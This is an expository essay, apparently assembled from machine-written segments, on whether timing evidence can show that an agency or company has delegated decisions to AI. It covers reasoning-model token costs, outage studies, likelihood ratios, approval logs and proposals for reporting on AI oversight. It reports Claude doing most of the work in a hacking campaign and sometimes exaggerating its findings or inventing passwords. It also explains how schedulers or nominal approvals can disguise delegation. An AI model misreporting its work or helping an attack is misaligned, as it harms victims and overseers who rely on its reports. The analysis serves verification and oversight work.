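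A program that checks claims against a fixed list of rules takes about the same fraction of a second for each one. If the benefits agency consistently took longer on difficult claims than on simple ones, that would once have been a fair sign that people were deciding them. It is a much weaker sign now that there are reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The number of tokens, or word fragments, in those steps roughly measures how much computation the model uses.

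De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared models' token counts with human response times on seven kinds of reasoning task. Within a task, the models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer. They also used the most tokens on the tasks that were slowest for people.

Some of this agreement could come from problem length, since longer problems take people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examined problems in which people and models choose between competing explanations. Length was strongly correlated with human response time (0.67, where 1 is perfect). The study controlled for length and still found that models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer. The result for GPT-OSS-120B,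 an open model from OpenAI, was highly statistically significant.

Models can spend more tokens on the same specific features of a problem that slow people down. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), people were slower on the harder version in all eight comparisons of arithmetic problems. Carrying a digit slowed them significantly when the sum was written in numerals, but not when it was written in words. GPT-OSS-120B also spent significantly more tokens on numeral sums that required carrying, whether its reasoning effort was set to low, medium or high. An operator might therefore not remove the resemblance to people by changing that setting.

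*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) makes the comparison closest to official decisions, using dilemmas in content moderation. It reports that harder dilemmas take more effort for both people and reasoning models, but notes that this correlation doesn't show that they reason in the same way. That caveat matters less to an inspector, who sees only how long a decision took, than to psychologists.

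*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) gave people and models tasks with 50 invented words and found no general correspondence between the tokens models used and human effort, although one model, o4-mini, used more tokens on the items that took people longer. An inspector therefore can't assume either way about whether a model would find the same disability claims hard as an official does.

If harder claims take longer, that is therefore still evidence against a simple rule-based program, but weak evidence against a reasoning model. The length of the times may distinguish people from such models even when both take longer on harder claims. Suppose a model needs thirty seconds for a simple claim and three minutes for a hard one, while an official needs twenty minutes and two hours. Hard claims take six times as long in both cases, but the times would show which was which. An agency could remove that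 difference by holding each result for forty times as long as the model took. But a ruling that appears before anyone could have read the file still shows that nobody read it before the decision.

An outsider would also need to know which claims were hard and how long each file was open, but published records rarely include either. The length of a ruling is a poor measure of difficulty, because longer documents take both people and models more time to write.

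### Does human judgement drift during the day?

Human decisions might also be recognisable by how their outcomes vary with the time of day. The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight judges, mostly on parole requests from Israeli prisoners. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. If all human decision-makers behaved like this, an office that granted requests at the same rate all day would look automated.

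In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers usually came last before a break and succeeded less often than those with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they accounted for legal representation.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, identified case length as another possible cause. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch tends to fill the remaining time with short cases, which are more often refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce part of the decline in favourable rulings without any change in how the judge weighed a case, so the original study probably overestimated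 the effect of fatigue or hunger.

Both criticisms make the drift weaker evidence that people made the decisions. If the cases heard just before lunch were weaker, software that decided the same cases in the same order would also refuse more of them then. To learn anything about the judge, an analyst would have to know that similar cases came up at every hour.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, using the judgements of nurses who assess patients by telephone. The nurses' judgements did not drift as the theory of decision fatigue predicts, and the statistical tests gave evidence that there was no effect, rather than merely failing to detect one. The study shows that experienced people can make decisions for hours without this drift, though it doesn't rule out fatigue in judges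 or benefits officials.

Human drift is therefore too inconsistent for its absence to be more than weak evidence of automation. Suppose that 30% of offices staffed by people show a drift, and 5% of automated ones do because of the order of their cases. Finding no drift would multiply the odds of automation by only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. A small drift is also hard to measure. If officials approved 50% of claims in the morning and 48% in the late afternoon, an analyst would need about 5,000 rulings from each period for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

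### What happens when the AI service stops?

Outages provide a different kind of evidence from the traces software leaves, because they show what happens when it stops running. ClueBot NG's failures showed how much Wikipedia depended on one bot. Economists have used ChatGPT's failures in the same way, since an outage at OpenAI is unrelated to what most of its users are doing that day.

*Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) compares share trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Trading volume fell during outages, and fell more for companies that had just released news. This suggests that some investors use ChatGPT to make sense of new information, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT chose their trades. An investor may wait for the service to return so she can get a summary of a long earnings report, then decide for herself whether to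 trade.

A national ban can serve as a longer outage. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub after Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that the programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting around the block rose, so some of the recovery may have come from programmers who regained access, while others may have gone back to working without ChatGPT. The output figures alone can't show how many programmers were in each group.

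*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of knowledge workers who have to do without the service. Asking people is one way to find out what a drop in output means, but an outsider watching the benefits agency can see only the output. If rulings normally appear with memoryless timing at an average of thirty an hour, a three-hour outage should contain about 90, give or take 9 or 10. A fall of a third would stand out in a single outage, but a fall of a tenth would reach twice the expected noise only after about five outages of that length.

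But a fall would show only that the agency needs the service, not whether the service makes the decisions. Officials might use a language model to translate medical letters or summarize files, and then weigh every claim themselves. If the model stopped, their rulings would stop too. A power cut would have the same effect, although the electricity company doesn't decide who gets benefits. The dependence may still be worrying, since officials who can't read a file without software may be poor at noticing what the software leaves out.

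If an agency's output doesn't fall during an outage, software may still be making the decisions. The agency could have a second supplier, run a model on its own computers, or release rulings from a queue that outlasts the outage. An outsider who doesn't know which service the agency uses might compare its output with the outages of twenty services. At the usual 5% significance threshold, at least one would probably appear to matter by chance.

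### What the AI provider can see

The company that runs an AI model has far better records than any outsider, showing when each request arrives, how long the model works, and when someone next intervenes. Anthropic used such records in its 2025 report on GTG-1002, the hacking group that worked office hours while Claude did most of the work. Anthropic treats the pace of the requests as proof that the model was acting autonomously rather than answering a person's questions one at a time.

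The pace of the requests shows that no person typed each one, but the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work is harder to assess. Anthropic corrected its first announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody outside the company had the logs needed to notice this error in the central measurement.

*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Ars Technica, 2025) reports doubts from other security specialists. Some compared the group's use of Claude to older hacking toolkits, which have automated parts of attacks for decades without anyone calling them independent attackers. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that the group could get a model to obey so reliably when it so often refuses or disappoints other users. These objections cast doubt on how much a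 high request rate reveals about who was in charge, but they don't refute the request logs.

The human share of the work also depends on whether one counts time or decisions. In the example of the attack that Claude prepared and a person then reviewed, the person supplied between about 1% and 14% of the time. But the person gave the only approval to continue, so by that measure people made all the decisions. People may also have done work that is missing from Anthropic's records. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords, so the operators had to check its results, and the records would not include any checking they did outside Claude.

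In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works for ordinary users after an instruction before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Longer stretches without human input don't necessarily mean that people have stopped paying attention. Experienced users let Claude act without asking for permission in over 40% of their sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. Whether they look more or less attentive than new users therefore depends on whether the record counts approvals or interruptions.

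Pistillo and colleagues cite another figure from Anthropic, that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. They use it to explain why companies are under pressure to remove people from the process. If a task takes ten hours and the model waits for eight of them, eliminating the waits would make the work five times as fast. This waiting would disappear in an organization that had removed its people, so such waits are one of the more direct signs of human involvement in any record.

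A long wait for a response to a proposal shows only that the software needed someone to respond. The log can't show whether the person was studying the proposal or doing something else, just as the time a fraud warning stays open on an employee's screen doesn't show whether the employee is reading it.

How waiting times change when the workload rises may be more revealing. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report the time from an automated monitor's warning to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. People can't suddenly work a hundred times faster, so a surge of warnings should lengthen the wait. At Anthropic's reported rate of about 50 human reviews a week, 5,000 warnings would take 100 weeks to clear. The company could assign more reviewers or ask them to hurry, but if the same staff cleared the backlog in an afternoon, their reviews could hardly have been careful.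 The same reasoning applies if claims at the benefits agency triple after a flood and the wait for a ruling stays the same.

A claimant might notice that the wait hasn't changed, but nobody outside can see the rest. Anthropic chose which figures to publish about GTG-1002 and about its users, and it could have published none. A provider also can't see whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the file. If the benefits agency runs an open model on its own computers, only the agency has a record of when the model worked and when it waited.

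## How much weight can timing evidence bear in checking an agreement?

An inspector who can't see an agency's internal logs can still use its publication times as evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly those times favor one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observed times under the first explanation divided by their probability under the second.

Suppose people at a one-site office issue 2% of their decisions between midnight and 6 a.m., because someone occasionally works late. A system that runs day and night issues 25%, since those six hours are a quarter of the day. The system's decisions are therefore 12.5 times as likely as the office's to fall in those hours (0.25/0.02), so a decision at 3 a.m. favours the system. A decision at 3 p.m. favours the office, but only by about 1.3 to 1 (0.98/0.75), because both issue most of their decisions during the other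 18 hours.

If the decisions are independent, the inspector can multiply their ratios, or equivalently add their logarithms. A night decision adds 2.53 in favour of the system, and any other decision subtracts 0.27. A quarter of the system's decisions fall at night, so each of its decisions adds 0.43 on average. The logarithm of 100 is 4.61, so about 11 decisions from an always-on system give an expected ratio of 100 to 1. An ordinary office would need about 22 decisions to reach 100 to 1 in its favour.

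The actual ratio after eleven decisions depends heavily on luck.

| Night decisions among eleven | Likelihood ratio | How often an always-on system produces this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 for the office | 4% |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 for the office | 15% |
| 2 | 14 to 1 for the system | 26% |
| 3 | 230 to 1 for the system | 26% |
| 4 or more | at least 3,750 to 1 for the system | 29% |

A few dozen more decisions would remove most of this uncertainty, as long as they are independent. If an official who stayed late uploaded eleven rulings together at 2 a.m., treating them as independent would mean raising 12.5 to the eleventh power. That would give more than a trillion to one in favour of the system, even though all eleven uploads came from one person working late once.

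### A ratio that more data cannot raise

Suppose the office were replaced with people whose decisions a scheduler publishes around the clock, a quarter of them between midnight and 6 a.m. The ratio would be 0.25/0.25 for a night decision and 0.75/0.75 for any other. Both equal 1, so no amount of data would help, as with the first two of the three offices described earlier.

An inspector usually doesn't know whether an institution has a scheduler, so she has to consider human offices with and without one. Suppose that 5% of institutions where people make the decisions publish around the clock, because they use a scheduler or work in shifts, and that 90% of institutions that delegate their decisions do so. A flat daily curve is then 18 times as likely at an institution that delegates its decisions as at one where people make them (0.90/0.05). A longer record can make her almost certain that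 the curve is flat, but it can't raise this ratio above 18, because the ratio depends on how other institutions publish. To improve it, she would have to learn more about those institutions or about this one's publication system.

Nobody has measured either percentage for public agencies. Researchers still dispute how many real people Twitter's bot detectors misclassify, even though there are far more labelled accounts than labelled agencies.

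### Why most flagged institutions may be innocent

When violations are rare, most of the institutions a test flags can be compliant, even if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose an agreement covers 10,000 institutions, and 1% violate it by delegating decisions that people should make. A test that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, a ratio of 18, would flag 90 of the 100 violators and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 585 flagged institutions, or about 15%, would be violators.

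The same result follows from the odds. Before the test, the odds that an institution is a violator are 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 18 gives 18 to 99, which is a probability of about 15%. To be 95% sure of a violation, an inspector would need a ratio of nearly 1,900 instead of 18.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Assumption | Violators | Violators caught | Others wrongly flagged | Violators among those flagged |
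|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Most violators have clerks who approve software's results in office hours | 1% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Honest institutions rarely publish around the clock | 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Violations are common | 30% | 90% | 5% | 89% |

The second row is the most worrying, because nominal approval is an easy way to delegate decisions without changing anyone's working hours. In that case, most of the institutions flagged by a timing test would be honest ones with night shifts or schedulers. Passing the test would also be weak evidence of compliance, since 90 of the 100 violators would pass.

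Negotiators could bring about the situation in the third row by requiring institutions to publish each decision promptly and to declare their shifts and offices. An inspector could then set aside institutions whose declared night shifts explain their night-time rulings, so far fewer honest institutions would look suspicious. Such a rule could improve the test more than any refinement of the statistics, although someone would have to check the declarations.

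The fourth row shows that the same flag can support different conclusions in different places. If one government has repeatedly broken similar agreements, an inspector has reason to start from higher odds of a violation by its agencies. That government will probably object that she has assumed its guilt, so the parties would do well to agree in advance on how to set the starting odds.

### Why three warning signs may count as one

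Suppose an agency publishes at night, issues an unusually large number of rulings and spaces them evenly. Each sign might appear in 90% of institutions that delegate and 5% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 18. Multiplying the three ratios gives 5,832. If 1% of institutions are violators, the probability that this agency is one would rise from 15% with one sign to about 98% with all three.

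But these signs may overlap, as night-time silence and burstiness do. A large agency issues more rulings than a small one and is also more likely to have night shifts, several offices and a program that publishes at fixed intervals. If the same 5% of honest institutions and the same 90% of violators show all three signs, the second and third signs add no evidence. The combined ratio is still 18 and the probability is still 15%.

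To measure how much the timing signs overlap, an inspector would need to count how many honest institutions that publish at night also space their rulings evenly. Without such data, it is safest to use the strongest sign and treat the others as possibly repeating the same evidence.

The number of rulings is more useful when compared with staff numbers, as in the earlier estimate of nine and a half minutes per claim. A scheduler can't change the time per claim, so it overlaps less with the hours of publication than the raw number of rulings does. The two signs still aren't fully independent, because a second shift missing from the agency's staffing records could explain both the night publication and the short time per claim.

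### What practitioners think of timing

Expert judgement has to fill some of the gaps in the data. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and human rights investigation, and propose three kinds of behavioural signature: the timing of a system's actions, how it makes decisions, and what it produces.

The case for timing evidence is that an autonomous system can carry out thousands of tasks in milliseconds or work without a break, while a system under human direction acts quickly after each command and then waits for a person to look at the result. The hacking group that used Claude left a record showing this second pattern.

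The interviews weakened this case but did not refute it. Only three experts assessed the signatures, the same three whose doubts about timing came up earlier, and they considered output the most reliable signature. For example, a person usually does the minimum a task requires, whereas an autonomous system may do far more than anyone asked.

Practitioners interviewed for another chapter were more favourable, calling activity-pattern analysis the most immediately applicable technique. They pointed to an AI agent that had been active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break. Nobody can stay awake and productive that long, so this is good evidence against a single human operator. But it would be weak evidence that an agency had no human operators, because seven people could cover the 56 hours by each working one eight-hour shift.

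A technique can be the easiest to apply today and still be unreliable, so the two groups don't directly contradict each other. Bollinger and colleagues rate timing low because it is easy to disguise. They rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings higher, as a medium-value sign that an institution is gradually giving control to software. These records are also easier to obtain.

Two other interviewees questioned the whole approach. A security engineer said that after years of trying to flag unusual behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that", and that descriptions of known threats had worked better. A software engineer thought it futile to try to tell agents from people by their technical traces and preferred to judge whether the output was harmful, much as Wikipedia judges bot-like editing by its conduct.

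These are the opinions of a few people, and Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework on a confirmed case. The interviewees were also mainly considering AI systems that hide from their operators. An office that gradually delegated its decisions without meaning to would have no reason to hide, so timing evidence might work somewhat better there, though it would still fail if a clerk released the results during the day.

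### What an inspector could do with a suspicious pattern

Negotiators have faced a similar problem with autonomous weapons. A drone attack can look the same from outside whether a remote operator ordered it or the drone's own software chose the target. A ban on autonomous attacks therefore limits what people may delegate to software, and its supporters have considered how timing evidence might help enforce it.

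Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests that sensors might reveal drones responding faster than any person could, and that people would find it hard to control a swarm of hundreds individually. But he notes that someone may simply have programmed the drones in advance to follow a fixed route. Like an agency's publication scheduler, this automates the visible action but not the decision that the agreement restricts. Physical evidence can be stronger. If investigators recover a drone that can't receive remote commands, they have much better reason to conclude that nobody was steering it.

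*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) gives unusually fast reactions a more limited role, as grounds for demanding the records of a particular attack. Those records would then have to show whether a person ordered the attack. Inspectors could also demand records of attacks chosen at random, so they wouldn't depend entirely on suspicious timing.

Timing evidence could serve an inspector of civilian institutions in the same ways.

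A statistical pattern is rarely enough to prove a violation. If 15% of flagged institutions are violators, an inspector who accused all of them would be wrong 85% of the time. Timing can sometimes refute an agency's declaration that its weekday staff decided a case. But an undeclared weekend worker might have decided it, so the agency may have violated its duty to make accurate declarations without having delegated the decision to a machine.

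The same 15% is quite useful as grounds for asking questions. An inspector who investigated institutions at random would have to examine about 100 to find one violator, but only six or seven if she investigated only the flagged ones. She would still need some random inspections to find violators that passed the test.

An inspector's questions should be easy to answer, because most of the institutions receiving them will be innocent. The inspector could begin by asking for the staff rota and the settings of the publication program. If a night shift explains the pattern, the inquiry can end there.

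A more intrusive step, such as an inspection, would need stronger grounds. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow challenge inspections of suspected sites when there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. An agreement on delegation could adopt the same threshold, but it would have to specify whether a suspicious daily curve counts as credible information. The case would be much stronger for a curve combined with a whistleblower's account, because the whistleblower may know who made the decisions.

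*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work as established ways of checking compliance. Timing evidence could make interviews more specific. An inspector could ask officials who was on duty at three o'clock last Sunday morning and which files that person read, instead of asking whether people make the decisions. Limiting interviews to an agreed set of questions would help protect confidential information. Intelligence work can succeed without the institution's cooperation, though not every state has the means to do it.

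**As a check on an organization's own records**, timing becomes considerably more useful, because an inspector can compare two accounts of the same event.

### Records that an agency can't rewrite

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, describe a way to check attack records for tampering without revealing military secrets. When an operator orders an attack, the control station saves the order, the images the operator saw and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It then computes a hash, a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone altered even one bit of it. The state keeps the record, while an international organization collects the hash and the time of the order. The weapon separately records when it fired.

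If inspectors later ask about the attack, the state hands over the full record and they recompute the hash. A match shows that nobody has changed the record since the station created the hash. The order's timestamp must also be earlier than the shot's, or the order can't have caused the shot. Altmann suggests that inspectors could wait months before asking, so that the information no longer helps an enemy.

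The benefits agency could use a similar system. Whenever an official approved a ruling, the agency would save the file she saw, her identity, and the times she opened the file and approved the ruling. It would immediately send a hash of that record to an inspectorate, which would note when the hash arrived. The medical details would stay at the agency unless an inspector later chose that case.

An inspector could then make several checks that publication times alone don't allow. If the agency published 5,040 rulings in a week but sent only 4,600 hashes, 440 rulings would have no record of an approval. If a ruling appeared on the website at 02:14 and its hash arrived at 09:30, the agency published the ruling before recording that anyone had approved it. The inspector could also examine a random sample instead of every case. If 5% of rulings had missing or altered records, a sample of 60 would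 include at least one such ruling about 95% of the time.

The hash shows only that the record is unchanged, not that it was true. If someone uses an official's password to approve a ruling, the system will preserve a record that names the wrong person. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, so they add the video and physical keys for which each operator is accountable. They also want the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment, but a video of someone's hands can't show whether the commander made that judgement.

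### What companies would have to report

Pistillo and colleagues propose seven measures of delegation for AI companies to report to governments or the public.

| What companies would report | How they would measure it | Does it use time? |
|---|---|---|
| How well monitoring software and people catch problems in agents' work | Share of planted flaws that get past both | No |
| How quickly people deal with warnings | Delays from action to warning, warning to review, and review to remedy | Yes |
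| How independently agents carry out research | A level from 0 to 5 for each type of task, with a note of any line of research that AI leads throughout | No |
| What agents can use without human approval | Computing power for experiments, and access to training runs and tests | No |
| Which decisions the company reserves for people | A list, which might include large training runs and internal releases of models | No |
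| Whether people use their own judgement when they approve reserved decisions | Share of planted flawed proposals that they reject | No |
| Whether agents make reserved decisions anyway | A description of each case | No |

The last three measures concern authorization, and none of them uses time. The only measure that uses time concerns the review of problems, where speed is desirable because an agent may continue to cause harm until somebody stops it. Very fast approvals, however, are a bad sign. If a company reported one average time for reviews and approvals combined, its oversight could appear to improve because staff had stopped reading the proposals they approved.

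The test with planted proposals, described earlier, comes closest to what an inspector of delegated decisions wants to know. But if the planted flaws were too subtle, even attentive people would do badly on the test.

Pistillo and colleagues also want independent assessors to examine the companies' reports, and they give an example of why voluntary arrangements may not be enough. In what they call the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped partway through.

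Another proposal is to measure the time people spend on oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests using software to track how researchers divide their working hours, and keeping lists of what AI systems may do with and without human approval. At the benefits agency, the lists would show which rulings require an official, and the time records would show whether the officials had enough time for them. If officials had claim files open for a total of 80 hours in a week with 5,040 rulings, they would have spent an average of 57 seconds on each. The software would also record a lot about employees, and the paper acknowledges that privacy concerns need to be resolved.

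### What timed approval logs would add

An average can hide large differences, so a log of individual approvals would be more informative. It would record when an official opened the file and when she approved the ruling, neither of which publication times show. An inspector could see whether she opened the medical evidence before approving the ruling, and how long she had it open.

Very short times would be the most revealing. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports from armed conflicts in which officers approved the output of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, which they spent mainly on confirming a demographic characteristic. Someone who reads 240 words a minute reads 80 words in that time. If an official approved a ruling twenty seconds after first opening a hundred-page file, she can't have read it, although some claims are simple enough to settle from the first page.

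Long review times are much weaker evidence of attention than short ones are of inattention. Suppose 80% of attentive officials and 40% of inattentive ones keep a file open for at least ten minutes. An entry of at least ten minutes then favours attention by only 2 to 1. If one attentive official in a thousand approves a long file within twenty seconds, and one inattentive official in five does, an approval that fast favours inattention by 200 to 1. An agreement that set a minimum reading time would weaken this evidence, because inattentive officials could wait before clicking.

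The order of events may be better evidence of independent judgement than their duration. The agency could require an official to record a provisional view before the system displayed the software's recommendation. If the log showed that she did this in each case and that her view sometimes differed from the recommendation, an inspector would have stronger evidence than a long reading time provides. But the log couldn't show whether she had asked a chatbot on her phone, or whether her manager would have let her overrule the software.

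Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing understanding directly. They call approving AI-written work without understanding it "meaningless", and note that Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" includes human approval of the output but doesn't require anyone to understand it. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI, and grade their answers. If the team didn't understand the work well enough, it would have to stop developing it, and the company couldn't release anything that depends on it until the team had corrected the problem.

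The team must thoroughly understand the design of the work and how it behaves in practice, but doesn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI model beyond what the industry understands. Someone responsible must understand each key aspect, but no one person has to understand them all. The auditors examine only a sample, which limits the cost. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check their work more carefully if they may have to explain it.

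An inspector could question a benefits official in the same way, such as by asking why a medical report didn't support a claim. A good answer would show that the official understands the case now, but she might have studied it only after learning that the inspector had chosen it. If an approval log showed that she first opened the medical report the evening before the interview, three weeks after approving the ruling, she couldn't have relied on that file when she approved it.
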